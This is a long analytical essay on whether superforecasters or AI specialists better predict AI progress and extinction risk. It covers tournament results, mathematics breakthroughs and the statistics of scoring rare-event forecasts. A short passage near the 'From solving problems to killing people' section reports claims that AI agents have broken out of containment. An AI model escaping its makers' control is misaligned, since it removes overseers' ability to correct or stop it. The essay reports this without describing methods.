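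On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. The specialists gave higher probabilities to the countries that later tested weapons, such as Pakistan and North Korea, and lower ones to those that didn't. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

Specialists and non-specialists both overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, but specialists did so less. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. The researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they studied, since those dangers make their work seem important, but this result shows that people who study a danger don't always overestimate it more than others do.

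The results may differ because building a nuclear bomb takes centrifuges, enriched uranium and years of work, which a specialist can learn about, while borders change because of wars and political crises that nobody can predict well. If so, forecasting AI capabilities may be more like forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, and forecasting whether people could contain a hostile AI may be more like forecasting border changes.

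The study is small, however. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as proliferation specialists. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the result as coming from easy questions in a calm period of history. The non-specialists were well educated but were not superforecasters.

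The 1997 group also answered a question closer to extinction, about the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nobody had done so since 1945. These are the average answers. The rows in italics give the figures that would follow if each group's ten-year answer reflected a constant yearly risk:

| Nuclear weapon used in combat within | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
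|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| *Constant risk from 5%* | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| *Constant risk from 13%* | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

If the risk is *f* in every decade, the risk over *T* decades is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. The specialists' average forecasts come close to this formula, while the others' rise much too slowly to fit it. The others might expect the risk to fall over time, but it seems likelier that they underestimated how quickly a small risk adds up, as people often do. Good generalists are supposed to handle probabilities consistently, but here the specialists did it better.

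The specialists also had better Brier scores than the non-specialists on nuclear war, 0.01 against 0.06, because they were less worried and no war happened. If a nuclear war had started before 2007, the non-specialists would have scored better, with 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that a sudden disaster will discredit the top forecasters whenever they took the risk less seriously than everyone else did. In the XPT, the superforecasters were the group that took the risk less seriously.

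### Aid programs and a new virus

David Rhys Bernard paid superforecasters and academics who studied anti-poverty programs for accurate predictions of such programs' effects after two to nine years. Clancy (2024) reports in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that the superforecasters' best guesses were not more accurate by a statistically significant margin, but that they were better at giving ranges that contained the true effect. A later version of the research, with 511 participants and nearly 26,000 forecasts, found that experienced forecasters and academics both beat members of the public.

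Part of the superforecasters' skill seems to have carried over to questions about aid programs. They had no special knowledge of these programs but were better at judging how little they knew, which could be even more useful on a subject as uncertain as AI extinction. However, they could compare each program with earlier trials of similar ones, so the questions were unfamiliar to them but not unprecedented.

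The COVID-19 pandemic was more novel because the virus was new and governments responded with measures that few people alive had experienced, although earlier pandemics were still a useful guide. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public. In April 2020, they asked everyone to predict four figures about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year, and to give a range for each that had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

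A well-calibrated person's ranges would have captured about three of the four figures, but the experts' ranges captured 1.8 on average, and the experts badly underestimated how large the pandemic would become. The public did worse, even the quarter who scored best on a test of numeracy. Being good with numbers didn't make up for knowing little about epidemics, even though this epidemic was unlike any the experts had worked on. Numeracy is only one part of what makes a superforecaster, so we can't infer that superforecasters would also have done worse than the experts. But the experts made their ranges too narrow, which is the kind of mistake that Bernard's superforecasters were better at avoiding.

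In October 2021, superforecasters correctly predicted that the world would have given 12 billion vaccine doses by mid-2022, but they didn't foresee the Omicron variant, which appeared within weeks. Forecasting tournaments test how well people answer questions that someone has thought to ask, but the danger from an unprecedented technology may be one that nobody has thought of.

### Clancy's three-in-four bet

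Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is one of the few people to have estimated how likely each XPT group is to be right. Clancy was working out whether faster science is worth the risk that it helps someone engineer a deadly virus. The answer depended heavily on which group to trust, because the biology experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 143 times as high as the superforecasters' did. Clancy gave about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters were right. The estimate concerns biological risk, and Clancy deliberately left out the dangers of AI itself, but the three arguments behind it would apply to AI as well.

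Clancy notes that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, and so presumably understood the opposing arguments best, gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among experts, the top fifth at this task put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, and the bottom fifth put it at 32%. Among superforecasters, the figures were 0.4% and 7%. The pattern is especially striking among the experts, because knowing superforecasters can't explain it as easily. However, a person could predict everyone's opinions perfectly and still share their mistakes.

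Clancy cites forecasts about asteroids, volcanoes and other natural disasters. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that such a disaster would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, while the third least worried gave 0.01%. AI has little to do with these disasters, so the gap suggests that general pessimism or optimism affects people's answers. Clancy thinks experts are more likely to be too pessimistic than forecasters are to be too optimistic. People who expect disaster may choose to study it, but optimists have no particular reason to do well in forecasting tournaments, where too much optimism loses points.

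This plausibly explains who becomes a risk expert, but it assumes that 0.01% is closer to the truth than 0.14%. Geologists and astronomers could help check that, and if the higher figure were closer, the same pattern would suggest that the optimists were biased. Tournaments also do little to correct optimism about rare disasters. A forecaster who gives a one-in-a-million chance to an event whose real chance is one in a thousand will almost always get an excellent score.

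Clancy's remaining argument is about track records, which Clancy calls scant. The evidence includes Bernard's study and a 2014 project in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Adding up their estimates gives 1.23 expected attacks at the low end of their ranges, 2.75 at the midpoints and 5.4 at the high end. There was apparently one attack, which fits the low end best. But if attacks occur independently, the chance of exactly one is 36% when the expected number is 1.23 and 18% when it is 2.75, so the result favors the low end over the midpoint by only two to one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the XPT's two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved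 by mid-2025.

Together, these arguments justify leaning toward the superforecasters on biological risk, but 3 in 4 looks somewhat generous. The case for favoring them on AI is weaker, because they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that superforecasters might not know enough about the subject, that experts might be biased toward seeing too much danger, and that both groups might be wrong. Researchers don't yet know how best to ask people about very unlikely events, so Karger values the figures as a common starting point for debate.

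Karger also described a surprising agreement between the 22 concerned and skeptical people whom FRI later brought together. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause human extinction or another very bad outcome within the next 1,000 years, such as the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The skeptics gave 30%. The two groups' estimates for 2100 had differed more than a hundredfold, though on a narrower set of outcomes. Many skeptics seem to think that AI is dangerous but the danger is further away. If so, which group to believe depends partly on how quickly AI will change the world, and judging that takes some knowledge of AI as well as good habits of reasoning.

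### When the generalist is a machine

Some of the best generalist forecasters are now AI systems. A typical one is an ordinary language model inside a program that has it research a question from several angles and combines the results. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one such system for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes and gave a 7% chance. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. Their agreement is impressive, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they were right.

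On questions that resolve sooner, AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting ability. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores dated from 2024. But the gap has also narrowed in live contests. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals led the best AI systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

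These systems are useful for comparing generalists with specialists because they combine good forecasting with wide technical reading. If superforecasters give low figures only because they don't know enough about AI, a well-read machine with similar skill should give higher ones. In September 2026 FRI launched a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. It is the source of the figure below 0.5% that Harford cites for 2030. The full set is considerably less reassuring:

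| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' forecasts are almost the same as those of the AI experts of 2022, and their long-range forecasts are more than twice those of the 2026 expert panel. Their forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 under the assumption that AI capabilities over the next six months would reach the upper end of each model's predictions.

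A generalist who knew enough about AI may side with the specialists, but the models' estimates don't establish this. The models learned from text that includes a great deal of writing by people worried about AI, and quite possibly the XPT results themselves, so they could be repeating the experts' estimates instead of confirming them. The superforecasters also answered in 2022, before most of the evidence that the models could draw on was available.

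The systems' skill may also depend on informative market prices and agreed base rates, and AI extinction has neither. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current price in a prediction market, which is already a good estimate. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 entrants and found that none reliably beat the price it had been given. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that its system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but fell slightly behind the market on 1,610 harder questions. In a survey of people who built forecasting systems for Metaculus, 40% of the 15 most successful said they had their systems calculate base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

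Nobody knows how quickly AI forecasting systems become less accurate as questions become stranger. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treats this as the main open problem now that the systems match top humans on traditional questions. Even a small change in a question's form can matter. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election. Experts told Alexander they expected the systems to improve gradually on such questions but thought they still trailed top superforecasters. Many forecasts about AI risk are conditional, since they ask what would happen if AI reached some level of ability.

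FRI is now studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilizations over thousands of years. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times, then compare a forecast with the range of outcomes. No one can replay real events this way, but the game could at least show whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to questions about cause and effect. Forecasting skill may already have failed to carry over to AI progress. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated that progress every year, although some experts doubt that this reflects a special problem with forecasting AI.

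## Who was closer when AI did something new?

If AI's novelty favors specialists, some sign of it should be visible long before 2100. AI experts and superforecasters should be about equally accurate while AI follows its usual trends, and the experts should be more accurate when it departs from them. AI has departed from its trends several times since 2022, and both groups had forecasts on record.

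### The tournament questions that have resolved

The 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025 covered biological and nuclear weapons, clean energy and carbon capture as well as AI. Across all of them, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were practically tied. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public was less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

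The groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
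| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters expected less. Even the AI experts gave the average outcome only about one chance in four.

From the outcome that surprised superforecasters least to the one that surprised them most, the experts' advantage in the table grows from a factor of 2.2 to 3.7. This seems to support the specialists' case, but the same pattern would appear if the experts simply expected a bit more progress on everything. For example, each group's forecast could be a bell curve over how fast AI might improve, with the experts' curve the same shape but centered on faster progress. The ratio between the two tails would then be larger the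 further out the true result lay, even though the distance between the curves stayed the same.

If we read each figure in the table as the chance of progress at least that fast, shifting the superforecasters' answers by a constant 0.65 standard deviations comes quite close to the experts' answers. The shift gives 43%, 25%, 21% and 9%, while the experts gave 43.5%, 21.4%, 25% and 8.6%. The experts were closer on all four questions, but nothing here suggests that they were especially good at predicting the strangest outcome.

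Two climate technologies made less progress than either group predicted. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that pull carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tons and experts 600,000. These were climate experts, not AI experts, but they too expected more of their technology than the generalists did, and this time it made them less accurate.

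Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two very simple methods across the 38 questions. One method assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the extended trend.

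### Expecting more or knowing more

A second contest produced a similar ranking on AI. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how AI systems would score on several benchmarks, including MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters working for the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

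That failure to adjust counts more against the superforecasters than the first miss, since revising estimates promptly is supposed to be their main strength. However, the best-calibrated forecasts in the contest came from Steinhardt and from the crowd on Metaculus, where anyone can take part, so generalists weren't bound to underestimate AI. The contest and the XPT also share a benchmark, so their results aren't fully independent.

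When AI progresses quickly, it is hard to tell whether experts understand it or just expect faster progress. One test is whether they can predict which tasks AI will master first. Experts who understand AI should get at least some of that order right, whereas a general expectation of faster progress would only move all their dates earlier.

AI researchers did badly in 2022 at predicting when AI would do something new. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded two surveys in which researchers with papers at leading conferences predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. The 2016 survey, with 352 respondents, looked excellent at first. Six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later or were overdue, and the researchers correctly predicted the year AI would write a passable high-school history essay.

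The 2022 survey used the same questions. This time nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. ChatGPT achieved five more about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years. The correlation between the tasks they expected AI to master soonest and the tasks it did master was only 0.1 to 0.2. They expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't when Alexander graded the predictions.

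This was the summer of the XPT, so AI researchers were failing to foresee the same progress as the tournament's forecasters. Most of the researchers worked on particular systems and may never have thought much about the milestones. Alexander suspects that many answered with whatever delay sounded right for an easy, medium or hard problem. If so, the good 2016 results were partly luck, because the "medium" delay happened to end just as language models began to improve rapidly.

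### Forecasts made since 2025

The LEAP panel is a more recent test because its members knew about ChatGPT when they answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of work hours in the United States by 2030, about four times the share at the time. The panel expected large changes, but nearly all its forecasts were well short of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

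Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared such forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

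Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low on the harder benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters or the public, but AI reached 53% a year before that.

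Forecasters also underestimated how long AI systems could work alone. The research organization METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task a system can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a person. Most forecasters expected the horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April. Todd had predicted six hours by December, and in October that looked about right.

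Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were also too low. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario known for predicting very fast AI progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by then. These forecasts matter for the comparison because they concern what happens after AI becomes capable. People could underestimate AI's test scores by years and still predict the near-term economy correctly. Someone who had known the FrontierMath scores in advance might well have wrongly expected a larger economic effect.

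Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he set many forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged what a low score means. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a system with a very low score may be only a few steps from doing well. Both are mistakes in extending a trend, which a careful generalist could have avoided and a specialist in one kind of model could easily have made.

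### The mathematics surprise

The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics, and specialists made some of them. In surveys, AI researchers had estimated when AI would prove theorems good enough for a top journal and, later, when it would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered a million-dollar prize for each.

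Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the researchers expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years and solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in 27. Todd reports that the next survey, in December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents, whose median estimate for the harder milestone was about 2054.

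| Survey of AI researchers | Theorems fit for a top journal | A problem of the Millennium kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2066 | not asked |
| 2022 | 2037 | not asked |
| 2023 | 2045 | 2050 |
| December 2024 | – | about 2054 |

Between the last two surveys, the expected wait for AI to solve a Millennium-type problem grew from 27 years to about 30, even though AI had improved a great deal. Charles Platt observed that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away, a pattern Alexander calls Platt's Law. The 2024 answer fits that pattern. Respondents seem to have been saying "very hard, but not impossible" more than calculating a date from their knowledge of AI.

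AI then solved several famous problems in a single year. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists the unit distance problem in May, the Jacobian conjecture in July and, in September, a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that includes an outside force. On October 6 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more, including a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

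On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. He had written it in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and volunteers needed about a day to check it. After several independent programs had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

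Hardly anyone, expert or not, saw this coming. Mathematicians, who know best how hard these problems are, were astonished too. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Proofs and Prompts' collection of responses to OpenAI's October results, Tim Santens wrote that he had considered the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis "complete science fiction." The full proof came about six weeks later.

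Generalists had given earlier dates than the AI researchers but were still far off. By June 2026 the median of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. That is nearly twenty years earlier than the researchers' answer, but the group was tiny and had up to 18 months more news to go on. Their question was also stricter, because it required the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a journal. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Metaculus forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis itself were still in the 2040s in July and at about 2035 just before the proof. Many of the forecasters rarely update their entries, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner.

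An AI forecaster did no better. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05% and added that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. It later recognized that its biggest mistake was failing to consider why someone would ask.

The LEAP experts came closer than the researchers of 2024. In the panel's 2025 paper, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6% a year, so success in the first year or so was unlikely but not absurd. Panelists with high figures often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Those with low figures mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. Knowing how seriously to take a company's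 announcement mattered most here, and that doesn't require being able to train a model.

### What the Riemann proof means for "unpredictable" ideas

Armstrong and Sotala, writing about AI forecasts in 2012, used the Riemann hypothesis as a model of progress that depends on an insight. They were right that nobody can schedule an insight, as forecasters were still about nine years off with a week to go.

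But people often treat an unpredictable insight as a distant one. Some of the XPT's teams gave low estimates partly because human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and it seemed a very good example of a distant breakthrough. If nobody can say when an idea will arrive, the need for one is no reason to be confident that human-level AI will take decades.

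The proof also makes it harder to separate insight from steady work. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he steered the work toward a promising combination of two ideas, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." If more computing power now produces new ideas as well as faster execution, some insights will become easier to forecast, because people can extend a trend in computing power. Specialists would be well placed to notice when that starts to happen, but the researchers surveyed in December 2024 hadn't noticed any sign of it less than two years beforehand.

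### How many surprises were there?

It is tempting to count every missed benchmark as another defeat for the superforecasters. A forecaster's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so a difference between two scores corresponds to a ratio between two probabilities. If the four AI outcomes in the XPT were independent, we could multiply the ratios in the first table:

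2.2 × 2.3 × 3.5 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

If the four outcomes were independent, someone who began with no preference between the two sets of forecasts would then favor the AI experts by 65 to 1, leaving the superforecasters a 1.5% chance of being the better guide. But the outcomes weren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and the same improvement raised scores on reading, exams and mathematics. If all four results reflect one surprise, the ratio is closer to that of a single question, typically about 2.8 to 1, which gives the superforecasters about a 26% chance.

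According to Todd, AI progress sped up again in 2024, and superforecasters again did worst at predicting it. A forecaster who misses once may have been unlucky, but one who has seen that miss and makes a similar one three years later has a bias to correct. Some forecasters have corrected theirs. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with top human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, and cites the open mathematics problems they have solved as one reason he changed his mind.

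In all these surprises, AI also beat expectations. While that continues, whoever expects the most progress will score best, whether or not they understand why. Company leaders are the clearest case. They have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also raise money by promising rapid progress and would probably have made similar promises if progress had slowed. Enthusiasts in the 1960s also predicted rapid progress, and they were wrong for decades. If AI stalled, we would learn much more about whether today's AI experts can recognize a slowdown or only ever predict acceleration.

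The evidence still justifies giving AI experts more weight than superforecasters on how capable AI will become over the next few years. The XPT forecasts will be tested again in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

### From solving problems to killing people

Some people think the mathematics results bear more directly on extinction. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The proof therefore can't be dismissed as AI solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. Yudkowsky also argues that the methods behind the proof should work on anything with a definite test of success, including making better AI. He compares the result to a company announcing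 a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which isn't a weapon but shows that the process works.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, computer scientists like him said they would wait to panic until they saw warning signs, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or solving Millennium problems. He thinks both have now happened, and he is impatient with colleagues who keep choosing a new sign to wait for.

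That is a fair criticism of anyone who made such a promise, but the two signs are evidence for different things. An AI that people can control would be just as able to prove the Riemann hypothesis as one they can't. The proof therefore brings both a safe future and a deadly one closer, but does little to show which is more likely. Agents that escape containment are more informative, because they bear on whether AI does what its makers intend.

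In the survey after the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070, and AI experts gave 6%. A superforecaster who now accepts that AGI is coming by then, but changes no other view, would therefore move only to 1%, and most of the gap with an equally sure expert would remain.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-range questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. Only a few of those questions were about AI, so a link between accuracy on AI and views about extinction could have gone unnoticed.

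## Could any track record settle who is right about extinction?

Nobody can have a track record of forecasting human extinction, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. A track record could therefore settle the dispute only indirectly, by showing who is good at forecasting something similar. Whether that could work depends on how people score probabilities and how many questions it takes to distinguish skill from luck.

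### Two ways to score a forecast

Suppose two people forecast whether a certain bank will fail this year. One says 3% and the other says 0.38%, the same figures as the XPT medians for extinction from AI by 2100. The table shows their Brier scores, which are squared errors, so lower is better. It also shows their logarithmic scores, which use natural logarithms. A perfect forecast gets a logarithmic score of zero, and worse forecasts get more negative scores.

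| Forecast | Brier score, bank survives | Brier score, bank fails | Log score, bank survives | Log score, bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.941 | −0.030 | −3.51 |
| 0.38% | 0.00001 | 0.992 | −0.004 | −5.57 |

If the bank fails, the two Brier scores are nearly the same, even though one person thought failure almost eight times as likely. The log scores are much further apart. Anyone who had said 0% would get a log score of minus infinity, which no success on other questions could offset. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic scoring for extinction risks because it is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities.

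Both rules are "proper", which means that people get the best expected score by saying what they believe. If an event has a true chance *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Even a perfect forecaster can't avoid the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for being wrong, and it is tiny when the forecast and the true chance are both small. Someone who says 3% when the true chance is 0.38% is penalized by an average of only 0.0007 per question.

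Luck can easily hide differences of that size. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers a forecaster who says 60% about events whose true chance is 50%. Over 100 questions, this person has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true chances. MacKay once won a World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002 points and concludes that the win was probably luck. In a simulation in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (Metaculus Journal), a forecaster who was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments.

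MacKay also gives a rule of thumb for yes-or-no questions. If two people's forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, their average Brier scores over 100 questions have to differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute scored only 38 questions in the XPT, so the gap there would have to be about 0.03. The near tie between superforecasters and experts on those questions therefore doesn't rule out a modest difference in skill.

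### What survival would tell us

Suppose the year 2100 arrives and humanity is still here. Someone who gave extinction a 3% chance had given this outcome 97%, and someone who said 0.38% had given it 99.62%. The evidence favors the lower figure by

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.027 to 1.

A person who began with no preference between the two figures would now give the lower one a 50.7% chance of being right. For the odds to reach 20 to 1, humanity would have to survive about 113 independent, comparable centuries (solving 1.027^*n* = 20 for *n*), which is roughly as long as people have been farming. Comparable centuries may not exist, because the AI systems of 2150 will probably pose a different risk from those of 2050.

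Extinction would favor the AI experts' figure by about 8 to 1, but no one would be alive to use that evidence. The XPT's forecasts of catastrophe are somewhat easier to test, because most people would survive one. An AI catastrophe by 2100 would favor the AI experts by 5.6 to 1, while the absence of one would favor the superforecasters by 1.11 to 1.

However, it would be a mistake to compare forecasters only after a disaster, because whoever always predicts disaster would then look best, even if they had been wrong every year until then. According to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), selecting forecasts by their outcomes violates the assumptions behind standard scoring methods. The uneventful years have to count too, even though each provides very little evidence.

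### Forecasters F and G

Perhaps people could instead show their skill on many other unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true chance. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. F is clearly better, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

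Their answer is on the order of a trillion with the Brier score and a hundred million with the logarithmic score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates very small risks.

The Brier figure is easy to check. F and G differ only when the true chance *p* is below 1%, and G's expected loss on such an event is (0.01 − *p*)². Averaged over all events, F's lead is

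∫₀^0.01 (0.01 − *p*)² d*p* = 0.01³/3,

or about a third of a millionth of a point per event. Luck is vastly larger. The variance of a single Brier score in this setup is about 0.039, so if F and G each forecast *N* separate events, the difference between their averages has a variance of about 0.078/*N*. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

0.01³/3 = 1.645 × √(0.078/*N*).

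This gives *N* ≈ 1.9 trillion, so Narayanan and Kapoor have the right order of magnitude. But the number is so large only because, in their setup, F and G forecast different events. F might be unlucky on one batch of toss-ups while G is lucky on another, and it takes an enormous number of events for that luck to average out.

In a tournament, people usually answer the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores on the 99% of events where they give the same answer, and luck could separate them only on the rest. By a formula in MacKay, the difference between their scores on an event with a chance *p* below 1% has a variance of 4*p*(1 − *p*)(0.01 − *p*)². Averaged over all events, that comes to about 0.01⁴/3, so

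*N* ≈ 1.645² × (0.01⁴/3) / (0.01³/3)² = 3 × 1.645² / 0.01² ≈ 81,000.

Of those 81,000 events, only about 800 have a true chance below 1%, and the others contribute nothing. If the organizers asked only about events that unlikely, about 800 shared questions would be enough. (This is slightly optimistic. Only about four of the 800 events would happen, and with so few, the bell-curve approximation puts F's chance of being ahead a little too high.)

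The logarithmic figure also changes, because Narayanan and Kapoor assume a variance of about 0.1 for both scores and leave out constant factors. The variance of F's logarithmic score is 0.25, and a full calculation gives about two billion separate events instead of a hundred million. With shared events, the number falls to about 110,000, or 1,100 if all the events have a true chance below 1%.

The XPT's two medians, 3% and 0.38%, are easier to tell apart than F and G. If one person answered 3% to every question in an independent set and another answered 0.38%, it would typically take about 160 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower figure if it were right, and about 80 in favor of the higher figure if that were right. Each question is like one of the 113 centuries, except that people can ask hundreds of questions at once.

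Testing forecasts of rarer events takes far more questions. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, while AI experts put it at one in 5,000. The evidence would favor the superforecasters by 20 to 1 only after about 15,000 comparable questions had resolved without a single event. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that track records can't test the most extreme forecasts in practice, but they are wrong about forecasts near 1%.

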